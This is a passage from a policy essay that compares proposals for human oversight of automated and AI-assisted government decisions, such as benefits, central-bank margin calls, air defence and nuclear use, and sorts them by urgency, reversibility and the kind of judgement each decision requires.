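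The Canadian scheme was built for benefits, permits and similar decisions about individuals. It has no test of urgency, so an irreversible decision due in ten minutes falls under the same rule as one due in ten months. Daniel Post's proposal for nuclear weapons does separate decisions by urgency, and would require the president to consult others whenever the situation is not time-critical. But it has no test of reversibility and assumes that the decisions are irreversible.

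The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to combining the two tests. EDPS (2025) considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. A designer can therefore choose how long that person has to intervene. A benefits office could hold every automated refusal for three days and a central bank could hold an automated margin call for ten minutes, but an air-defence battery could hardly hold its fire for more than a few seconds.

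War on the Rocks instead sorts decisions by the kind of judgement they require. It recommends that allied governments agree now on which judgements should stay human, before they have fully integrated the systems, and predicts that the boundary between human and AI judgement will move unevenly as AI improves. Sorting this way is useful because two decisions can be equally urgent and irreversible while only one of them depends on political values. But moving the boundary as AI improves requires a way to measure that improvement, and hardly any exists for questions such as whether an adversary will back down.

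Most of these proposals rely on a human decision as the safeguard. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this is quickly becoming the default in American public-sector rules, and doubts that a human reviewer is enough to preserve accountability. The two tests suggest when human review is worth the delay. A reviewer who had to approve every server disconnection in advance would waste her time, and she would do more good by checking a sample afterwards and correcting mistakes. If a decision is irreversible, a later review comes too late, so she needs enough time and information to reject it beforehand.

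Stern and Wiener propose an expert review of counterterrorism measures, including wars, similar to the White House's existing review of the costs and benefits of major health and environmental rules. The reviewers would have to count the new dangers a measure creates as well as those it reduces. A review office could not complete this work in ten minutes, but it could decide in peacetime which kinds of decision count as urgent and which as reversible.

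Someone will still have to classify cases that nobody foresaw, and a leader in a hurry may call them urgent. A government could require verifiable evidence of the deadline, as in the tighter rule for nuclear first use. It could also let any senior adviser move a decision to the slower procedure by naming a consequence that the government could not undo.
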